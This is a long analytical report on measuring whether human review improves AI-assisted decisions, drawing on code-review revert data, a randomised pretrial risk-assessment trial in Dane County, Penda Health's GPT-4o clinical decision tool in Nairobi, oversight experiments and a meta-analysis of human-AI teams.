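Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before, and most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the code of 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points.

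The merge rate fell six points, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. Merge rate is a poor measure of quality because more lenient review lets more code through. They therefore also looked at reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. That share should have risen if weaker review had let through many changes that the company soon had to withdraw.

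### What a revert shows and what it misses

A revert is a useful sign of failure because it means somebody decided that the company was better off without a merged change. It leaves a dated record and doesn't depend on a survey or a grading model. It resembles reversing a bad repair in IT operations, except that here a person usually has to notice the problem first.

The revert rate is a limited measure of faults because it depends on people noticing them. If fewer people read the code, they may find fewer faults, and the rate can fall while the number of faults rises. Developers also fix many faults by adding a correction instead of reverting the original change. Code that works but is hard to maintain may cause trouble only years later, when nobody is likely to revert it. Conversely, a team may revert a sound change because it launched too early.

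Reverts can also fall as a share of pull requests while their number grows. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer made 1.8 times as many pull requests as before and 1.4 times as many reverts, so the share fell by about a fifth. The share is a better guide to the quality of a typical change, but the number matters more to customers if each revert means another service disruption.

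The researchers also looked for corrections by checking whether developers opened a bug fix in the same part of the code within 7 or 14 days of merging AI-written work. Developers did this more often than after other work, but they also opened more new features, which suggests they were simply busier. The extra tendency towards fixes was only 0.3 percentage points after 7 days and could easily be chance. Without data on which files had changed, the researchers could not tell whether a fix repaired the earlier pull request or something unrelated.

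The revert figures have a similar gap. They count how many pull requests were reverts but don't trace each one to the change it undid, so readers can't tell whether an AI agent wrote the withdrawn code, or whether a person had read it, approved it without comment or never seen it. Linking each revert or fix to the original pull request and its approval would supply that information.

The steady revert rate is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, as He and colleagues conclude. It does not show that the lost human review was unnecessary. Automated review may have caught the same faults, human review may have caught few, or the faults may not have surfaced yet.

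A company could tell these explanations apart by choosing at random which low-risk pull requests get a human review in addition to the automated one, then counting linked reverts, fixes and outages over the next few months. If developers normally revert 2% of changes, the company would need about 3,000 pull requests in each group to detect a rise to 3%. The company in this study averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month, so it could gather enough within a few months even if only a third were suitable.

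## Pretrial release in Wisconsin: a randomised test of advice to judges

Dane County, Wisconsin, randomised whether a judge saw a risk assessment and its recommendation before making a bail decision. A judge decided every case, because the law generally requires it, so the court could not choose at random which cases a person reviewed, as a software company can with changes to its software. The experiment tests whether a recommendation improves a person's decisions. Less directly, it also tests whether a person who can override the tool does better than the tool would alone.

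### The tool and the judge's choice

The tool is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points-based score that does not learn from new cases. It uses nine factors about a person's criminal history, plus age, but not race or gender. It rates the risk of missing a court date and the risk of new criminal activity on separate six-level scales, and adds a yes-or-no flag for new violent crime. A fixed formula then combines these scores with local information, such as the county's resources, to recommend either a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or cash bail, which requires the person to deposit a set sum before release.

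Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from the experiment. They call the analysis an illustration of their method because the data are interim. The sample is around 40% of the enrolled cases, according to a preprint of the paper (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). In 18% of the cases the person missed a court date, in 25% there was new criminal activity, and in 5% there was new violent criminal activity.

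The results concern the judge's choice of bond, not whether the person was detained. A person given a signature bond may still be held if immigration or other authorities ask the jail to do so, and some people given cash bail pay it and are released.

### How far the advice moved decisions

The software calculated a recommendation in every case, including those where the judge did not see it, so the researchers could count how often the judge's decision would have matched it anyway.

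| Judge's decision and tool's recommendation | Judge did not see the advice | Judge saw the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Judge chose a signature bond, tool chose cash bail | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Judge chose cash bail, tool chose a signature bond | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |

Judges' agreement with the tool rose from 69.9% to 75.5%. The overall use of cash bail barely changed, from 25.2% to 25.6%, because two opposite changes nearly offset each other. When the tool recommended a signature bond, the share of people given cash bail fell from 14.9% to 11.4%. When it recommended cash bail, that share rose from 43.3% to 51.6%. Comparing only the overall rates would miss these effects.

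### Why a court sees only half of its mistakes

Suppose a tool recommends releasing 100 people. The judge releases 80 of them, and 8 miss court. The other 20 stay in jail, where they have no chance to miss a court date. If all of them would have appeared, releasing everyone would have led to 8 missed dates. If none of them would have, it would have led to 28. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem, because the decision determines which cases get an outcome. (It differs from the problem with clinical risk scores, where treatment changes the outcome a hospital sees.)

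The gap matters because the court's records look the same whether the judge is excellent or careless. Suppose a judge detains 20 of 100 people, and 8 of the 80 released miss court. An excellent judge might have detained 20 people who would nearly all have missed court. If the judge had picked the 20 at random, only about 2 of them would have.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes running into the same problem at a lending company. D'Amour could check the software's prediction against repayment records when it would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, but not when it would have approved a loan that the officer had refused, because there were no repayments to record.

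### Comparing decisions without the missing outcomes

Ben-Michael and colleagues avoid part of the problem by comparing two randomly formed groups. In a made-up example, each group has 100 people, and the judge sees the tool's advice for only one group.

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released and appeared in court | 72 | 76 |
| Released and missed court | 8 | 9 |
| Detained | 20 | 15 |
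| Detained but would have appeared | Unknown | Unknown |

Let N be the number of people in each group who would appear if the judge released them. Nobody knows N, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. Without advice, the judge needlessly detained N − 72 people. With advice, the figure is N − 76. The difference is 4 whatever N is, so the advice prevented 4 needless detentions and added 1 missed court date. That makes 3 fewer mistakes per 100 people, although the total number of mistakes in each group remains unknown. (With groups this small, the difference could easily be chance.)

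Whether the advice helps depends on the weight given to each kind of mistake. If a needless detention is c times as bad as a missed court date, the advice changes the total harm by 1 − 4c. With c = 1, the harm falls by 3. If c is below 0.25, meaning that a missed date is more than four times as bad as a needless detention, the advice makes matters worse. D'Amour points out that an evaluator can calculate the result from two figures that many organisations already track, the share of people approved and the share who are approved and then fail. He favours setting the weights openly because the two kinds of mistake often harm different people. For example, a lender loses money on a bad loan, while a wrongful refusal harms the applicant.

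The method has an advantage over comparisons of treated and untreated patients, because it does not require the judge's reasons to be on record. A judge may act on something that no database contains, such as how the person behaved at the hearing. The method does need three other conditions:

- Chance decides which cases come with advice, and every case could have fallen into either group.
- The advice affects a person's later behaviour only through the judge's decision. A judge who told someone "the score says you will run" might change what that person did next.
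- Seeing the advice in one case does not affect the judge's decisions in others.

The county's random assignment guarantees the first condition. The researchers included only first arrests to make the third condition more credible, but a judge could still learn from the tool over time.

The method's definition of a mistake is also limited, because it depends only on what a person would do on a signature bond. If somebody would miss court on either kind of bond, the method counts cash bail as the correct decision even though it achieved nothing.

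### The judge alone, the judge with advice, and the tool alone

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the judge's decisions when the advice was available, whether the outcome measured was missed court dates, new crime or new violent crime.

The result does not rule out a small benefit. In a simple comparison of groups this size, the margin of error would be roughly five or six percentage points, although the researchers' adjustments for the details of each case may have narrowed it. The advice also had little opportunity to help. If its only effect was to change about 5.6 decisions in every 100 to match the tool, it could have prevented at most about 5.6 mistakes per 100 decisions, even if the judge would otherwise have been wrong in all of those cases. The trial is better evidence about how this tool works with a judge who often disagreed with it than about what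 advice could do if judges relied on it more.

No group in the experiment followed the tool automatically, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how the tool would have done alone. In the group without advice, the uncertainty comes from the 89 people (9.4%) to whom the judge gave cash bail without seeing that the tool recommended against it. Either the judge or the tool was wrong about each of them, and nobody can tell which. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the difference in error rates could therefore vary by about 19 percentage points, twice 9.4%. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow this range by combining information from both groups.

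The range is still enough to show that the tool alone would have made more unnecessary demands for cash bail than the judge did. The judge gave signature bonds to the 195 people for whom the tool was stricter, so their outcomes are known. If 39 of them missed court, the tool would have demanded bail unnecessarily from the other 156. Even if the judge was wrong about all 89 people for whom the judge was stricter than the tool, the tool would have made 67 more unnecessary demands.

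In the preprint, this excess was especially large for non-white arrestees, although race is not an input. Comparing the tool alone with the judge who had its advice gave similar results. The judge, who could override the recommendations, therefore demanded unnecessary bail less often than automatic adoption would have. This advantage came from the judge's own decisions, since the advice did not measurably improve them. Part of it may also reflect the formula's settings, because a county that tolerated more risk could have the formula recommend cash bail less often for the same scores.

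The preprint also varied the relative weight of the two mistakes. For missed court dates, the evidence favoured the judge alone over the tool when an unnecessary demand for bail counted at least 1.63 times as much as a missed date. For new violent crime, the threshold was 0.35. Below these thresholds the evidence was inconclusive, and it did not favour the tool at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the same inputs to Llama 3, a language model, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It too was harsher than the judge and made more mistakes overall. This test used one older model and one prompt, so it is weak evidence about current models. They also looked for cases where the PSA might be worth showing to the judge. For new criminal activity, the best rule they found was to show it only when the scores were relatively high and the violence flag was on,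 which would have reduced mistakes by about one percentage point.

### What an override shows about a judge

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), by contrast, found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made overrides that were no better than random. They also reported that the remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The data came from one US city and began in October 2016, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary.

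That study belongs to a line of research that relies on courts where cases reach judges more or less by chance, rather than on a randomised trial. If one judge releases 90% of defendants and another releases 70%, researchers can use the lenient judge's cases to learn how some of the people the stricter judge would have detained behave when free. This fills in part of the missing information, provided the two judges receive similar defendants.

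The two studies may be compatible, because they cover different places and define success differently. Ben-Michael and colleagues count unnecessary bail as a mistake, and the Wisconsin tool did badly on that measure. They say Angelova and colleagues looked at misconduct among the people judges released. A tool could rank defendants by risk better than most judges and still recommend bail for too many of them. The Dane County preprint also found no sign that seeing the advice helped the judge to reject it in the right cases.

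A high agreement rate does not by itself show that a judge relied heavily on a tool. In Dane County, the judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendations in 75.5% of cases when the judge saw them and in 69.9% when the judge did not. Many of the 232 recorded overrides were probably also decisions that the judge would have made anyway. To measure the tool's influence, a court has to store recommendations that the judge did not see.

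Mistaken overrides are also easier to detect when they are lenient. If a judge grants a signature bond against advice to set bail, the court can later see whether the person came back, but it usually can't tell whether bail was needless when a judge sets it against advice to release. In Dane County, judges overrode advice to set bail 162 times and advice to release 70 times. If a court reviewed only the failures it could see, it would find fault only with lenient overrides, and judges might respond by setting bail more often.

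The record also does not show why a judge followed the advice. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that decisions changed even though the underlying risk predictions had not. Albright's results are consistent with recommendations reducing the damage to judges when a release goes wrong. If so, a judge may agree with the tool because agreeing is safer, without having been persuaded.

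Elections can have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that just before an election, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct changed little. Someone who read only the records might think the judges had briefly come to trust the tool.

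Written reasons would help reviewers, but they may show how a judge defended a decision rather than how the judge reached it. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large criminal courts, found that they cited risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. The judges were under pressure to clear heavy caseloads, follow the law and withstand public scrutiny.

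### Kentucky's return to old habits

Advice can also lose its effect over time. After Kentucky made risk assessments compulsory, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to a 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson, reported in The Intercept (2020). More than half of that gain had disappeared by early 2016, so a study of only the first few months would have overstated the lasting effect. Stevenson said judges were "going back to their prior ways".

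The decline alone doesn't show whether the judges' decisions got worse. The judges may have learned that the tool missed important factors, or they may have returned to habits that kept low-risk people in jail, and a count of releases can't distinguish the two. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, concludes that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. It also finds substantial gaps in research on how judges respond to them.

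### Why a trial can misstate the long-run effect

Wang and Baiocchi explain why the effect of advice depends on how often a person has seen such advice before in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (July 2026). They separate four effects.

| Judge's experience of the advice | Good outcomes in 100 cases |
|---|---|
| Has never seen it | 70 |
| Sees it for the first time | 76 |
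| Has seen it in every case, including this one | 72 |
| Saw it in every earlier case, but not in this one | 66 |

The immediate effect is a gain of 6 (76 − 70). The habituation effect, which comes from growing used to the tool, is a loss of 4 (72 − 76). These add up to the global effect, a gain of 2, which a court would get if it adopted the tool permanently. The skilling effect is a loss of 4 (66 − 70), so judges who came to depend on the tool do worse without it than if they had never had it.

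Dane County randomised individual cases, and the same judge decided cases with and without advice, so neither group shows how a judge would decide after always having the tool or never having it. Suppose that seeing the advice in half of the cases produces half of the habituation effect and half of the skilling effect. Cases with advice would then have 74 good outcomes per 100, and cases without it 68. The trial would show a gain of 6 per 100, three times the true long-run gain.

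The trial could also understate the tool's value. The PSA uses only a few factors, so a judge who saw it often could learn which ones raise the score and apply them in cases without advice. Decisions in both groups would then improve, and the difference between them would shrink. In an earlier analysis, the Dane County team looked for signs that advice in one case affected later decisions and found none. Wang and Baiocchi note that the team acknowledged the test may have been too weak to detect such an effect.

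Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 took account of changes in people's behaviour. They propose randomising the decision-makers instead of the cases. Some would always have the tool, some would never have it, and others would gain or lose it at different times. In their simulations, this avoids the bias of randomising cases but makes the estimates less precise. It may also need more judges than a single county has. Several counties could run such a trial together, but they would have to keep the tool unchanged throughout because the method assumes that only the judges' behaviour changes.

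### The case for judicial discretion

All of these comparisons measure decisions by a few outcomes, mainly missed court dates and new offences, but judges must also consider other things. The law may require the least restrictive conditions that will protect the public, and someone held for a week may lose a job or a home even if the forecast about them was right. A judge may expect a person with a high score to miss a hearing and still grant a signature bond because jail seems out of proportion to the charge.

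Scores also combine risks that call for different responses. Robinson, Sassaman and Stevenson (2018) write in *Pretrial Risk Assessments*, a guide for judges, that "risks don't just have magnitudes-they also have flavors". One defendant may miss court because she has no transport, while another may leave the state. Both count as failures to appear, but a lift to the courthouse would solve only the first problem. In Dane County, judges can also order monitoring, drug testing or no contact with a particular person. The analysis leaves out these conditions, so a judge who chooses a suitable one gets no credit for it.

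The Dane County study also measures new crime imperfectly, because it counts arrests, which depend partly on where the police patrol. Robinson and colleagues warn that a tool whose inputs reflect unequal treatment by race and class will produce scores that reflect it too. A judge who departs from those scores may make fairer decisions but appear less accurate.

These arguments justify letting judges override the advice, but they do not show that any particular override was wise. Judges can also use this freedom to detain someone out of prejudice or fear of bad publicity, and *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* gives grounds for worry about how they use it. If discretion serves purposes that the usual outcome measures miss, a court could ask judges to state the purpose of an override before anyone knows the result. It could then record days in jail, lost jobs and whether a reminder or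 a lift got the person to court.

Robinson and colleagues suggest using the tool more narrowly, to identify a large group of people for immediate and automatic release so that judges can spend their time on the harder cases. In the Dane County group without advice, releasing everyone the tool recommended for a signature bond would have spared 89 people the cash bail that the judge demanded. Nobody knows how many of them would have missed court, but the county would find out how such people behave if it adopted the rule.

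## Clinicians, merchants and pooled experiments: whether people with AI advice decide better

In Dane County, a risk assessment changed some of the judge's decisions without measurably improving them. A chain of clinics in Kenya has reported a clearer gain from an AI tool that checks a clinician's work during the patient's visit. Two randomised studies there compared clinicians who had the tool with those who did not, which tests whether advice helps a person decide better but not whether the AI would do better alone. Experiments with heart recordings and car parts come closer to answering that second question, because they also compare people against the AI or software alone.

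### An AI check on clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients usually see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised year of practice, and who can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to check the plan a clinician has drafted and recommend changes. Whenever she finishes part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines, the software sends the record to the model, which returns one of three colours. Green means no concern. Yellow means a moderate concern, which she can open or ignore. Red produces a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing, although she can still leave her plan unchanged.

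WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the case of a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. The tool showed a yellow alert to check his heart because his heart rate was high, and she heard a whoosh through the stethoscope. A specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says she would have sent the child home without the alert.

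In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) tested whether the tool improves decisions more generally. From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave it to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The comparison covers 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it. The paper reports 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579.

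To count errors, 108 physicians read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored each part of the visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The main results cover the period from 1 March, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool.

| Part of the visit | Relative reduction in errors | 95% confidence interval | Visits needed to avoid one error |
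|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's history | 31.8% | 21.9% to 40.5% | 11.3 |
| Tests | 10.3% | 1.0% to 18.8% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9% to 24.2% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8% to 18.3% | 13.9 |

These figures imply that the reviewers found a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and a treatment error in about 57% without it and 49% with it. The tool helped, but the reviewers still found an error in about half of the treatment plans made with it.

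OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and chose the reviewing physicians, and 17 of the 18 authors worked for Penda or OpenAI. The reviewers did not know which group each case came from, which limits how far these interests could have influenced the scores. However, the reviewers often disagreed. Their agreement on whether a treatment plan contained an error was 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement of this kind tends to hide a real difference rather than create a false one.

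A bigger concern is that the reviewers saw only the notes. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool were writing about 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 in the other group. By prompting clinicians to write more, the tool could raise their scores without changing how they treat patients. That probably explains some of the improvement in recorded histories, but it's a less convincing explanation for the fall in wrongly prescribed medicines, which the reviewers also found.

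### From better decisions to better health

Penda calls patients eight days after a visit to ask how they feel. Among those who answered, 3.8% of the patients whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and more than 60% of patients did not answer.

Patients' behaviour was also a poor guide to the quality of their care. Patients who reviewers judged had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Some may have been content because they got the antibiotic they wanted. A clinic that counted returning patients as failures, as Alibaba did with repeat contacts, might reward clinicians who overprescribe.

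A later trial at the same clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), used patients' health as its main outcome. It enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and gave the tool to 52 of 103 clinical officers, chosen at random. An expert panel decided which patients had a treatment failure, such as death or unresolved symptoms, within 14 days. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, according to WEMU, and no author lists an OpenAI affiliation.

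Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the group with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the result was not statistically significant. WEMU describes it as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which could mislead readers into thinking that treatment failed for fewer patients in the group with the tool.

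The adjustment can reverse the direction of the result because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At another, the numbers were 90 and 585. An invented example with two clinics shows the effect:

| | Patients with the tool | Failures | Patients without the tool | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
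| Clinic with sicker patients | 1,600 | 48 (3%) | 400 | 16 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 400 | 3 (0.75%) | 1,600 | 16 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 2,000 | 51 (2.55%) | 2,000 | 32 (1.6%) |

The tool reduces failures by a quarter at each clinic, but total failures are higher with it because most of the patients treated with it attend the clinic with sicker people. In the real trial, the estimate favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. The adjusted figure is therefore the better one to use, but it is still too uncertain to show a benefit.

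In the trial, as in the earlier study, clinicians with the tool wrote better plans. Physicians who reviewed 2,000 visits rated these clinicians higher for diagnosis, treatment and note-taking. But there was no clear difference in whether clinicians used antibiotics correctly, diagnosed high blood pressure or recognised malnutrition, and those with the tool identified slightly fewer people at risk of diabetes.

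Better decisions could still improve health by an amount the trial was too small to detect. Suppose the tool prevents a treatment error in 7 of every 100 visits, as in the earlier study, and one in 20 of those errors would have led to a treatment failure. The tool would then prevent 3.5 failures per 1,000 patients. That is within the range Agweyu and colleagues estimate for the true effect, from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 to 1 more. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

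Fourteen days is also too short to show some benefits. If Njeri had sent the boy home, his cold might have cleared up within two weeks, and the visit would have counted as a success in the trial.

### How clinicians used good and bad advice

In the first study, Penda tracked how many visits were "left in red", meaning that the tool's last check of some part of the record still showed a serious concern. It also ran the tool for some clinicians without showing them its alerts, much as the Dane County software calculated recommendations that the judge did not see. At first, clinicians left 35% to 40% of visits in red whether or not they could see the alerts, so the alerts were making little difference.

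Penda then appointed respected colleagues to promote the tool, coached clinicians individually and showed them how their rates compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. The reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors, which had been small and statistically insignificant in the first month, also grew. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) calls Penda's effort crucial. However, Penda also sped up the software during the first month, so the study can't separate the effects of coaching, faster alerts and practice.

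Penda rewarded clinicians for a falling rate of red alerts, which measures agreement with the AI. A clinician could clear an alert by improving the treatment or just by adding the sentence that the model was checking for. The colours partly matched the reviewers' judgements. Reviewers found treatment errors in 68% of visits left in red for treatment and 54% of those left in yellow, but also in 34% of those left in green, which carried a reassuring tick.

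Clinicians also seemed to learn from the tool. The share of visits in which its first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the alerts, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. The later trial began at the same clinics four days after the first study ended. If its comparison group included clinicians who had already learned from the tool, the measured benefit would be smaller than the true one.

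The trial's expert panel examined 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the alerts, partly followed 57.3% and did not follow 23.2%. The panel considered the clinician's response justified in only 28.4% of cases. These clinicians often failed to act fully on good advice, which is a different problem from automation bias.

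The clinicians also accepted some bad advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,469 records from 2024, when clinicians still had to open the tool themselves. It found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of the AI's responses. In 67 of these cases, the harmful content appeared at least partly in the clinician's final notes. The tool reduced a risk in the clinician's original notes in 118 cases. Follow-up reviews found no patient who had come to harm from the AI's advice.

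The figure of 67 may overstate how often clinicians were misled, because about a third of the harmful responses had left out an important possible diagnosis. A clinician whose notes also left it out may have missed it on her own. Even so, the review found harmful advice more often than Penda's own earlier audit, which found none in 99 usable cases. At the later panel's rate, the audit should have found about eight, so the auditors probably applied a more lenient standard or saw a different mix of cases.

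One death shows why a record must include what the clinician saw. During the first month of Korom and colleagues' study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which the tool issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. The software did not always display alerts reliably and did not yet record whether clinicians acknowledged them, so nobody can tell whether the clinician rejected the advice or never saw it.

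### When the AI gradually stops working

Most of the advice at Penda was sound, but Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested what people do when an AI that starts out reliable gets steadily worse. They asked 48 participants to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. They call the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, then edited its recommendations to include more errors in each successive set of ten recordings.

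| Recordings | AI correct | Participants correct after seeing the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 90% | 81% |
| 11 to 20 | 60% | Above 60%, but below their unassisted level |
| 21 to 30 | 50% | Above 50%, but below their unassisted level |
| 31 to 40 | 0% | 58% |

The people who saw the advice did worse than the AI while it was reliable, and worse than people working unaided once it became unreliable. In the last set, where every recommendation was wrong, participants gave the same wrong answer as the AI 42% of the time. There were only two possible answers, so any wrong answer matched the AI's.

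After the experiment, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

Half of the participants had to make their own judgement before seeing the AI's. Schlicker and colleagues expected this to protect them, but it did not. In the last set, those who judged first were right 52% of the time after seeing the advice, compared with 65% of those who saw it first. Each group had only 24 people, so the gap could be due to chance, and the result is stronger evidence that judging first did not help than that it did harm. By contrast, Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which clinicians who saw an AI's suggestion before forming their own view were noticeably more likely to defer to it.

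A possible explanation is that participants who judged first came to doubt themselves, rather than the AI, after repeatedly disagreeing with a system they believed was 96% accurate. They became less sure of their initial answers as the AI got worse, although those answers were no less accurate than before.

The experiment has important limits. Everyone heard the sets in the same order, and in the last set the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording. They intended the mismatch as an extra warning sign, but it may have confused people and lowered their scores. The participants had no patient to examine and no other symptoms to consider.

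The participants also never learned the right answers, so the experiment tests human review without an outcome check. Someone with the answers could have detected the fault quickly. The AI made four mistakes in the second set of ten. If it had performed as advertised on normal and abnormal recordings, it would have made that many mistakes in such a set only about three times in a thousand. A hospital that regularly had specialists check ten of the AI's classifications would have had good reason to investigate when most of the participants noticed nothing.

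Giving outcomes to the same busy doctor may not be enough. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked physicians to decide which patients should receive a fictitious treatment. An AI had wrongly labelled some patients as more sensitive to the treatment than others. The physicians had information that contradicted the labels but did not use it to override them. In a second experiment, the treatment had no effect, and the physicians did not realise this. People don't reliably compare the outcomes of treated and untreated patients in their heads, but a monitoring team with complete records could calculate the difference.

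### More than 100 experiments together

Earlier research suggested that adding a person to a good AI can make its results worse. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled more than 100 experiments with over 300 results in total. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

They measured the gap with Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of scores. The result was −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. If scores typically vary by 10 points around their average, a g of −0.23 means that the combination scores 2.3 points below the better of the two working alone. This small loss is an average across experiments with very different results. Combining people and AI produced gains where people did better than the AI alone,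 and losses where the AI did better than people.

Simple arithmetic can produce this pattern. Let a be the share of cases that the AI gets right, f the share of its mistakes that the person corrects, and s the share of its correct answers that she wrongly changes. Then:

combined accuracy = a + f(1 − a) − s × a

Suppose a person who scores 70% by herself corrects half of the AI's mistakes and spoils a tenth of its correct answers.

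| Out of 100 cases | Strong AI | Weak AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone correct | 90 | 60 |
| Mistakes she corrects | 5 | 20 |
| Correct answers she spoils | 9 | 6 |
| Person and AI together correct | 86 | 74 |

She reviews both systems with the same skill. Her reviews raise the weak AI's score but lower the strong AI's, because the strong AI gives her few mistakes to correct and many right answers that she might change to wrong ones. In this example, her reviews help only if the AI is right less than about 83% of the time. To improve a more accurate AI, she would have to override it more selectively.

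With the strong AI, the combination scores 16 points more than she does alone and 4 points less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues would count this as a loss because they compare it with the AI's 90. A clinic that could not legally let an AI treat patients would see a large improvement. The negative average in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis is therefore compatible with the better-rated decisions at Penda, where the comparison was with clinicians who had no AI.

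Later reviews focus on why an accurate model may not make its user's decisions accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) notes that a laboratory instrument gives a clinician data to interpret, whereas an AI system often gives her an interpretation, which can influence her reasoning. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026) reports that physicians frequently reject correct suggestions in favour of their first impressions, and may accept wrong ones that fit what they already believe. In the formula, rejecting correct suggestions raises s and accepting wrong ones lowers f. Experience may not solve this, because it can make a physician more confident in a mistaken first impression.

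### Merchants who overrode a retail tool

Companies often let managers override automated decisions because a manager may have information that the software lacks. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, tested this policy at a car parts retailer where merchants could override a data-driven tool. They compared the results with those of the tool alone and measured success by profit, so the experiment did not depend on reviewers' opinions of what makes a good decision.

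Overall, the merchants' overrides significantly reduced profitability. However, the merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, and worse on mature and declining products.

One plausible explanation is that a tool working from past sales has little data on new products. A merchant might know that a popular car model is nearing the age when a certain part wears out. For a part that has sold steadily for ten years, the sales history probably reflects most of what the merchant knows, so an override is more likely to come from habit or attachment to the product.

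In an invented example, merchants override a tool's recommendations 100 times. Thirty of the overrides are for growing products, and each earns $200 more than following the tool would have. The other 70 each earn $150 less. The company gains $6,000 and loses $10,500, so overrides cost it $4,500 overall. Banning them would save that $4,500, but allowing them only for growing products would leave the company $6,000 better off than a ban would.

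To find such a rule, a company has to record the product's stage with each override and compare the results with those of similar cases in which it followed the tool. If it searches enough categories, overrides will look profitable in some of them by chance, so it should test any rule on new decisions before relying on it.

### How the benchmark changes the verdict

The right comparison depends on the decision the organisation faces. A clinic deciding whether to buy an AI tool should compare its staff's decisions with and without the tool. A retailer deciding whether to let merchants override a tool it already has should compare the merchants' decisions with those of the tool alone. An organisation that is free to choose any arrangement, including removing the person or the AI, should compare the two together with whichever does better alone.

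A favourable result on one benchmark is weak evidence about the others. The Dane County judge demanded unnecessary bail less often than the tool would have, but the tool's advice did not measurably improve the judge's decisions. At Penda, nobody tested whether GPT-4o on its own would have produced better treatment plans than the clinicians who received its advice.

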